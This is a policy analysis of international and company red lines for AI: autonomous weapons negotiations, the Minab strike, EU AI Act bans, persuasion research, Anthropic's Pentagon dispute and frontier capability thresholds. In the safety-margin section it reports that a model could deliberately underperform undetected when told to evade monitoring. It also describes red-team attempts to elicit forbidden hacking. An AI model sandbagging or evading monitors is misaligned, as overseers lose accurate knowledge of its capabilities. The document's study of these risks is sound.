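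The convention's review conference then ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will instead draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons and had told the preparatory meeting that they could reduce harm to civilians. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it.

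The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but they require judgements, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Their duties fall on states and people, so a person must still make that judgement when software picks the target and the time of the attack. The existing rules do not specify how much that person must know or how far in advance they may make the judgement.

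Supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as campaigners against landmines did after the same convention produced only partial restrictions in 1996. Such a treaty would probably not bind the United States or Russia, and it would leave out armed groups. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, point out that any motivated group can build a mobile weapon from commercial parts and open-source designs. They want roboticists to develop their own red lines for what they publish.

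The negotiations also made some use of simulation. According to the programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, offered delegates four workshops during the last session. These covered invented battlefield situations, each with questions about whether an attack would be lawful, and were closer to legal casework than to a wargame. Delegates can discover that a draft rule gives no answer in a plausible case, which helps them decide where to set the rule, but they learn much less about whether a commander who is losing a battle would obey it.

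### What human control requires of an operator

Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) call for "meaningful human control". Drafts from the expert group in Geneva, the GGE on LAWS, instead referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the group's last session shortened to "control and human judgment". The group's *Rolling text* (2025) has the most concrete list of duties. The September report has since replaced that draft, but the list still gives a good idea of what human control would involve.

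If an officer wants to send an armed drone to look for tanks along a road, the draft requires a human in the chain of command to first assess whether the attack would be lawful, taking into account how the drone identifies and selects targets. The officer must be able to anticipate the drone's effects, and so limits the area, duration, types of target and number of attacks. The drone must not significantly change these limits itself, for example by learning during the flight. Someone must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must be able to disable itself. Its operators need training in its weaknesses and an interface they can understand.

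None of this requires the officer to see a tank before the drone fires, because the officer exercises control beforehand by setting limits. That may be enough in an empty desert with a flight time of ten minutes, but it is less likely to be enough on a road that refugees start using an hour after launch. The main task is deciding which situations are acceptable, and the term "context-appropriate" leaves that to each army.

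The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two firmer limits. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, because software may fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The other would restrict autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service. Unlike a tank, which rarely changes status, the bus may be a lawful target when someone enters it in the system but not when the weapon arrives.

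The draft that states were about to weaken contained neither limit. One of them concerned "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", which the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had described as a moral red line in August, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

Governments also disagree about the words they did accept. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Russia said each state should decide the form of control for itself. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an October 2026 post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, is aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

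The September text still provides for parts of meaningful human control, including a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's expected effects. But it is hard to see how an officer could meet that requirement with a weapon that is neither predictable nor explainable.

### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had reportedly once been part of the compound.

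The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web.

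If a human did approve the strike, the United States complied with the rule Bessent described in November, but the approval did not protect anyone. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, so if ten officers had shared the approvals around the clock, each would have had about fourteen minutes per target. Planners had presumably prepared many of the targets well before the war, which would have left more time for checking, but that would not have helped an officer who had only the same outdated file. To catch and correct the error, someone needed the authority to remove the target from the list and either a recent image of the site or a way to hear the warnings.

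It is fair to question whether the Minab strike was a failure of AI, because similar errors have happened without it. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after intelligence officers relied on outdated maps and databases. Software may have contributed to the Minab strike mainly by increasing the number of targets, and therefore the number of bad records that reached a pilot. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether a slower process would have spared the school.

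An officer's signature is necessary but not sufficient. A better rule might also limit how many approvals an officer can give per hour, require a recent check of the target, and oblige the army to record what the officer saw. To help set the hourly limit, researchers could run an exercise in which they give experienced officers a list containing some outdated targets, vary the pace, and count how many errors the officers catch. The officers would probably catch more errors than they would in real operations, since people who know they are being tested look for mistakes. But the exercise could still show that some pace is too fast.

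### Surveillance and other civilian uses

All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. They included China but not the United States, which was not a member at the time. The recommendation states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them better or worse as a result. The recommendation also says that, as a rule, states should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. It has no legal force. It also does not define mass surveillance, so a government can claim that putting cameras on every street is crime prevention instead.

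Article 5 of the EU's AI Act turned some of the same ideas into law. Its first eight bans have applied since February 2025.

| Banned practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Same condition |
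| Social scoring | Applies only if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Collecting faces from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | Applies only to untargeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
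| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Allowed for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Allowed for finding certain victims, stopping grave threats and locating suspects in listed serious crimes |

Most of these bans are conditional, so only parts of Article 5 are strictly red lines. The rule on live identification, which mainly concerns facial recognition, has the most elaborate conditions. A member state must first pass a law that permits it. A court or independent authority must then approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police may start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, the police must stop and delete the data. Lighter rules apply to searches of recorded footage, which gives police an incentive to record people and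 identify them later.

A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than double the maximum fine for hiding that a chatbot is an AI. But each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined, so a police force that breaks the rule on live identification might not be fined at all.

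In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed to add another ban to Article 5. It covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban applies if a company sells a system for this purpose or releases one without reasonable safeguards against it. A company can therefore breach the ban because of what its model can produce, which makes this the Article 5 ban closest to a limit on capability.

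### Manipulation, persuasion and harm to children

Participants in the Global Call's London workshop discussed red lines on mass manipulation and harm to children. Some advocates would also forbid superhuman persuasion, meaning AI that changes people's minds more effectively than the best human persuaders can. Proving that a particular system caused a particular belief is difficult, because a voter who talked to a chatbot also read the news, argued with relatives and saw advertisements, and may not know which of them changed their mind.

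Experiments can, however, measure the average effect of persuasion by AI. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) studied 19 language models and more than 700 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. They compared people whom a model had tried to persuade with a control group. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive with additional training for persuasion, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive with instructions on how to argue. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

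Such a trial can show that a model persuades people without identifying which individuals it persuaded. A regulator could therefore test a model against a persuasion threshold before release, even though a ban on manipulating voters would be hard to enforce afterwards. But a limit on persuasive ability would also block beneficial uses. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in their chosen conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability in its safety framework, and it now handles persuasion through rules on use.

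The EU bans AI manipulation only when several conditions are met. The system must use techniques that people don't notice, or that are deliberately manipulative or deceptive. These must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, so a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. But the regulator must still work out what the person would otherwise have decided. Political manipulation is especially hard to fit into the rule because a changed vote isn't an obvious injury to the voter.

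Injuries to children raise a similar question of cause. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI after his suicide. A federal judge let the case proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. The parents of a 16-year-old boy in California have sued OpenAI on similar grounds. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he had shown signs of risk for years and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. Courts have to weigh such claims case by case, which is slow, and a treaty body could hardly do it.

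Rules about conduct are easier to write than rules about harm. A ban on producing sexual images of children needs no proof that an image hurt a particular child, because making it is the offence. An inspector could likewise test whether a companion chatbot starts sexual conversations with accounts that belong to minors, or continues a role-play after a user mentions suicide. These rules would still miss subtler harm, such as a child gradually ceasing to see friends.

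### National bans in twenty jurisdictions

The preference for rules on conduct is also common outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues, who counted the 127 national prohibitions, left out any country with a frontier developer. They defined this as a company that had trained a model using more than an estimated 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in a Californian law. The study includes France and Canada because the models of Mistral AI and Cohere are below that threshold.

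The researchers divided laws, guidance, national strategies and bills into individual provisions. They recorded provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions (and how to detect breaches), and the reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded when a jurisdiction had no such rule, and asked local experts to check the results. The figures date from 30 July 2026.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have rules in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions are in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Four-fifths of the bodies responsible for the rules, such as regulators of banks or online platforms, had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. These bodies already supervised the organisations that use AI, which helps to explain why most of the prohibitions address uses. The researchers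 say the drawback is that "enforcement waits on harm".

International campaigners worry mainly about dangerous abilities that models acquire in training, such as helping with weapons or resisting shutdown. A country without a frontier developer cannot license the company or inspect its laboratory, but it can punish a local bank or school that misuses the model, so its laws focus on misuse. The difference between these laws and the international debate may therefore reflect what governments can enforce more than what they fear.

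Schwab and colleagues argue that such countries could close many of the gaps in their own law without waiting for a treaty on capabilities. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose work they discuss, partly disagrees. He considers these countries' attempts to constrain frontier developers counterproductive and thinks they should concentrate on how people use AI. The effect of a foreign rule depends partly on whether it changes the model itself. A European rule gives little protection if a developer can satisfy it with extra paperwork and sell the same model everywhere. If the developer has to train in safeguards, and making a separate version for each market is too expensive, other countries benefit as well.

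### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company's red lines depend on its customers accepting them, and governments are the most powerful customers. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US military but sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and in February 2026 it gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its restrictions. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems.

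Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human oversight. It did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. It also said that surveillance law had not kept pace with AI. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and browsing, and a model can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The company regarded the designation as punishment for its public position.

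The Pentagon said that it had no interest in illegal surveillance and that existing law and policy already dealt with both concerns. In its view, a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. It also worried that a company that objected to a mission and kept influence over its model might change or withdraw the model when soldiers depended on it.

Each side has won in one court, because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In California, a federal judge temporarily blocked one designation in March, and in August the court found it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills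 Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Both courts considered how the government may treat a supplier that insists on the two red lines, and neither had to decide whether the red lines were wise. The Pentagon could also get around the restrictions easily by turning to other suppliers. OpenAI reached an agreement with it within hours of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI said that its contract contained similar limits, but it accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", so the permitted uses depend largely on what the law allows.

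The Pentagon's strongest point is that voters didn't choose Anthropic's executives, and that a different company might set its limits for worse reasons. That is a good argument against leaving such limits to companies, but it does not apply to limits set by a legislature or a treaty. If Congress forbade the same two uses, the Pentagon could no longer describe them as lawful.

### Do security exemptions empty a ban?

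The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. South Korea's AI law has a similar exception, and campaigners compared the two at an event during the Geneva talks in September. Critics argue that such exemptions leave out the organisations most capable of causing the harm. An intelligence agency has more data and less outside scrutiny than any shop with a facial recognition camera, so a ban on mass surveillance that exempts the agency mostly restricts organisations that lack the means to carry it out.

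Defenders of the AI Act can point out that its military and national security exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for those purposes, so the Act applies if an army lends its system to the police for ordinary law enforcement. Police forces, employers and schools do not share the exemption, and they make many of the decisions that affect people's daily lives. Intelligence agencies are still subject to other laws. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. The EU could hardly have gone further, because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

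This is a reasonable defence of a domestic law, but it works less well for an international red line, which exists to restrain governments. A treaty against mass surveillance with a national security exception would permit almost everything its supporters wanted to stop. The EU's procedure for live facial recognition is a better model because it gives the police an exception but makes them justify each use to someone outside the force. An intelligence service could answer to a court that sits in secret, although other countries would then have to trust that court.

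States sometimes give up their exemptions. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to use such weapons "under any circumstances", with no exception for national security. The ban was easier to accept because many generals thought poison gas unreliable and could achieve most of the same aims with conventional weapons. Similarly, few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But surveillance is useful to governments every day, so a surveillance ban without exemptions will be much harder to obtain.

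## Limits on AI help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks

International law already bans chemical and biological weapons, and most countries punish hacking, so a ban on using AI for these purposes would add little. Advocates of red lines therefore also want to limit what AI models are able to do. The most specific limits so far are the capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks, which the signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to define.

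### From a feared harm to a required response

A developer starts from a harm it wants to prevent and works towards a threshold, a test and a response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for biological weapons roughly as follows:

1. The harm is an attack that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
2. In the threat scenario, terrorists with basic scientific training try to make a known biological agent but lack the expertise.
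3. A model crosses the "High" threshold if it gives such novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could give them.
4. Testers first run automated tests with pass marks that OpenAI has fixed beforehand, and may then ask experts to investigate further. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker will look for ways around refusals.
5. If the model is over the threshold, OpenAI must secure it against theft and put effective safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it.

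The second step has no settled method. Jackson and colleagues describe how nuclear engineers have approached it since the 1970s, by breaking a possible accident into smaller failures, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. This works for a reactor because engineers can list most of the ways it might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI model. One proposed substitute is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which an attacker's chance of success at each stage depends on the earlier stages.

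The right threshold depends on how the chances of success at each stage of an attack combine. In a hypothetical attack with five stages, a novice with a 50 per cent chance at each would succeed in about 3 per cent of attempts. A model that made success at one stage certain would double that to 6 per cent, while a model that raised the chance at every stage to 70 per cent would increase it to 17 per cent. Modest help with every stage can therefore be more dangerous than perfect help with one, unless nearly everyone fails at that one stage.

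### Three companies' thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyberattacks, so no level of hacking ability triggers a response by itself. Anthropic's usage policy covers hacking separately. OpenAI has two thresholds in each area. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, has one in each, along with lower "alert thresholds" that prompt a closer look.

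| Company | Biological and chemical thresholds | Cyber thresholds | What it reports having reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: significantly helps people with, say, a science degree to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophe. Higher: replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | None | Has applied the safeguards for the lower threshold since May 2025, at first as a precaution |
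| OpenAI | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats. Critical: enables experts to develop highly dangerous new ones, or completes the work without human intervention | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | High in biology since July 2025, High in cyber since February 2026, Critical in cyber since September 2026 |
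| Google DeepMind | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Alert thresholds in both areas during 2025, but neither full threshold as of November 2025 |

In November 2026, OpenAI rated both of its new GPT-6.2 models Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

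Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If testers instead compared each model with the one before it, every release might add too little to reach the threshold.

The frameworks cover chemical and nuclear weapons less thoroughly than biological ones. In 2025 OpenAI stopped setting thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because nobody can study the subject fully without access to classified information. It does set thresholds for chemical weapons, but it prioritizes biological tests and treats their results as indicators for both chemical and biological weapons. A model that is better at chemistry than at biology could therefore get too low a rating.

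The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors verify compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, would be a natural body to fix this. A report prepared for it in March 2026 dealt with AI. The convention already obliges its members never to help anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons, which could cover a government that knowingly supplied an AI model for that purpose. But the inspectors' routine work is checking chemicals and chemical plants, and they have no procedure for examining a model that a company sells to the public.

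### What uplift studies measure

Uplift is the extra help that a model gives with a harmful task. To measure it, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task and internet access, but let only one group use the model. A model that does very well on an exam may still give little help to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or can't carry out its advice.

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to the model scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for the control group. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, so it turned on the stronger safeguards.

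Producing a weapon takes much more than a good plan. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. Only 5.2 per cent of those with access to language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

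This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but much less so about current ones, because a laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, and developers have usually replaced the model by then. The very low completion rate also makes a small effect hard to detect, and even a small effect could matter if very many people tried.

Tests before a release have to be much faster. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered a final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. It found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models. But when OpenAI switched off the separate filters that screen conversations, an early version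 rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with all the safeguards on had always refused these requests, so the public was probably never exposed to the problem.

The higher biological thresholds concern original research, so testers focus less on novices and more on whether a model can do a scientist's work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory OpenAI test in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. In another test, the model must carry out a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms.

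### How Astra crossed OpenAI's cyber threshold

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach a Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It concluded on 1 September that Astra had met the threshold, and released the model two days later.

The main evidence comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra took control of the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating far less text. It also found and used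 two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

These results are impressive, but they do not establish on their own that the threshold has been met. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples come from browsers and an operating system. Someone had to judge that success there would carry over to systems such as the software that runs a power station. That assumption seems sensible, but an inspector from a rival country might not accept it.

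OpenAI then had to show that Astra was safe enough to release. It tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, and Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Because Astra did not always refuse, OpenAI added filters and monitoring, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to repair their own systems. Safeguards also require more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring models during training and testing adds about 20 per cent to the computing used to run them.

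A Critical rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model, because the company was free to do so once it was satisfied with its own safeguards.

### A safety margin with invented numbers

A developer that waits until a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level has probably waited too long. How much earlier it has to act depends on how fast models improve, how often it tests them and how inaccurate the tests can be.

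All the numbers in this example are invented. A government forbids models that can solve more than 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. Scores rise by 4 points a month, the developer tests every three months, and a test may understate a model's real ability by 10 points. The developer must act at:

50 − 10 − (4 × 3) = 28 per cent

Suppose the model scores 28 per cent in January. Its real ability may already be 38 per cent, and by the next test, in April, it may have gained another 12 points and reached the limit. If it had scored 30 per cent in January and the developer had carried on, it could have crossed the limit in March without anyone noticing.

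With monthly tests, the developer could wait until 36 per cent, but with tests every six months it would have to act at 16. If progress doubled to 8 points a month, it would also have to act at 16 under the original schedule. In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic planned to assess its models every three months and to keep a sixfold buffer in computing power between its tests and the danger level. In 2024 it moved to a six-month schedule, with an earlier assessment if computing grew enough, and dropped the fixed buffer. It explained that frequent tests left too little time to be thorough, and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. Both reasons are fair, but less frequent testing and less certainty each call for a larger margin.

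The 10 points for understatement are the hardest to estimate. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring. On a small test, a model can also score too low by chance. In a set of 20 tasks, like the one OpenAI built for Astra, each task is worth 5 points, which is more than a month's progress in the example.

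With a margin, the developer must restrict a model that scores 28 per cent, even though the model may well be harmless and a competitor may not do the same. If governments choose the margin, they are deciding how many false alarms to accept in return for missing fewer dangerous models, and testing cannot settle that choice.

The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to respond. If the developer needs two months to build safeguards while training continues, it must act at 20 per cent. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient 25 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it had begun tightening security before that announcement, after the Hugging Face incident. A simulation exercise cannot reveal how capable a model is, but it can test how long executives and officials take to agree that an ambiguous score warrants action.

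### Who marks the test?

A company that sets a threshold, designs the test and judges the result has an interest in the outcome. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a Boston think tank, objects that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI", though it credits OpenAI with disclosing facts about Astra that went against the company's interest.

Each company also makes the final decision itself. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, under the oversight of a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the published report leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps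 govern the company asks for one. Crossing a biological threshold would not by itself require an outside review.

Companies have some good replies to the criticism that they rate their own models. They know their models best, and outsiders often cannot test a version without safeguards unless the company provides one. OpenAI does not always choose the rating that suits it, since the Astra rating delayed parts of a valuable product's development and release. SecureBio's work also shows that outside testing can lead to changes in a model before release.

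Even so, SecureBio had less than three weeks, and OpenAI decided what SecureBio received and when. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and let four research organisations, including METR, work inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. But these assessors study alignment (whether models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring, so OpenAI still judges how well its models can hack or help with a weapon.

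The objection is therefore largely right, but it supports using outside examiners more than it counts against thresholds. Anthropic partly agrees, suggesting in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

### Have companies moved their thresholds?

A more serious accusation is that companies loosen their rules when their models get close to the limits those rules set. The evidence from the 2025 and 2026 revisions is mixed.

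| Date | Framework | Main changes | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | Recommended security levels for each threshold and added the risk of deceptive models | Tighter |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, 2.1 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, but dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Dropped thresholds for nuclear weapons and persuasion, added one for AI self-improvement, and allowed weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Mostly looser |
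| May 2025 | Anthropic, 2.2 | No longer required security against sophisticated insiders at its current level | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3 | Removed a tenfold cut in attackers' costs from its cyber threshold, and added a threshold for manipulation | Mixed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, 3.0 | Stopped promising to hold back models regardless of what competitors do, but added regular risk reports | Looser, with more disclosure |
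| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic, 3.1 | Clarified its threshold for AI research and its freedom to pause in other cases | Little change |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic, 3.2 | Let its governing trust request outside reviews | Tighter |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, 3.3 | Rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Hard to say |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, 3.4 | Showed complete risk reports to fewer staff, but had to disclose when it leaves something out of the public version | Mixed |

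The timing of the May 2025 change looks bad because Anthropic weakened the security standard on 14 May, eight days before applying it for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main danger was a trick that lets many users get past the model's safeguards, and that theft of the model by a skilled employee would add little. This argument may be correct, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it six months earlier.

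Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* more substantially in February 2026. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was well below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or that every competitor that will has strong safety measures, though in a close race it may never have such evidence.

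OpenAI is a partial counterexample. It kept the wording of its Critical cyber threshold from April 2025 until Astra met the threshold in September 2026, and it applied that wording to its own flagship model. Its plan for responding was less clear. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but did not. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay about the 2025 version, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

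OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller projects under stricter controls and held back its largest run until 28 August. Four days after restarting that run, it announced that Astra had met the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI therefore never accepted the rating while lacking safeguards it considered adequate, so the rule to halt everything never clearly applied. The company said in August that it would revise the framework, and in late September it was still working on rules for training its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

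Companies can reasonably reply that a framework nobody revises would soon be useless. Anthropic, for example, later judged that its 2023 threshold for models that survive and spread on their own was too low to call for stronger safeguards. But it is hard to tell an honest correction from a convenient one when the people making it also benefit from it. A treaty could address this by letting experts revise a threshold while keeping the old wording for any model already in training.

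### Models that nobody can recall

Most of the safeguards described so far run on the developer's own computers. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing. The developer cannot take the model back if someone later discovers a dangerous ability.

One answer is to test the model as an attacker would use it. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment before the company releases a model's weights, and suggests that testers retrain the model to bring out its dangerous abilities. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and concluded that even the retrained version stayed below the High level in biology and cyber. Such tests only help a company decide whether to release the weights, and do not make a more capable model safe.

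Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. A limit of 50 per cent on that test would have ruled out the new model with or without the removal. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

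Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up part of its model's ability when, as far as anyone knows, no law required it to. But hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which many customers pay for, so a developer can't remove a model's hacking ability without losing some of its programming ability. Removing dangerous knowledge may be more practical in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of fairly small models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted extensive attempts to retrain them on the missing material. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection against a user who already has the right documents.

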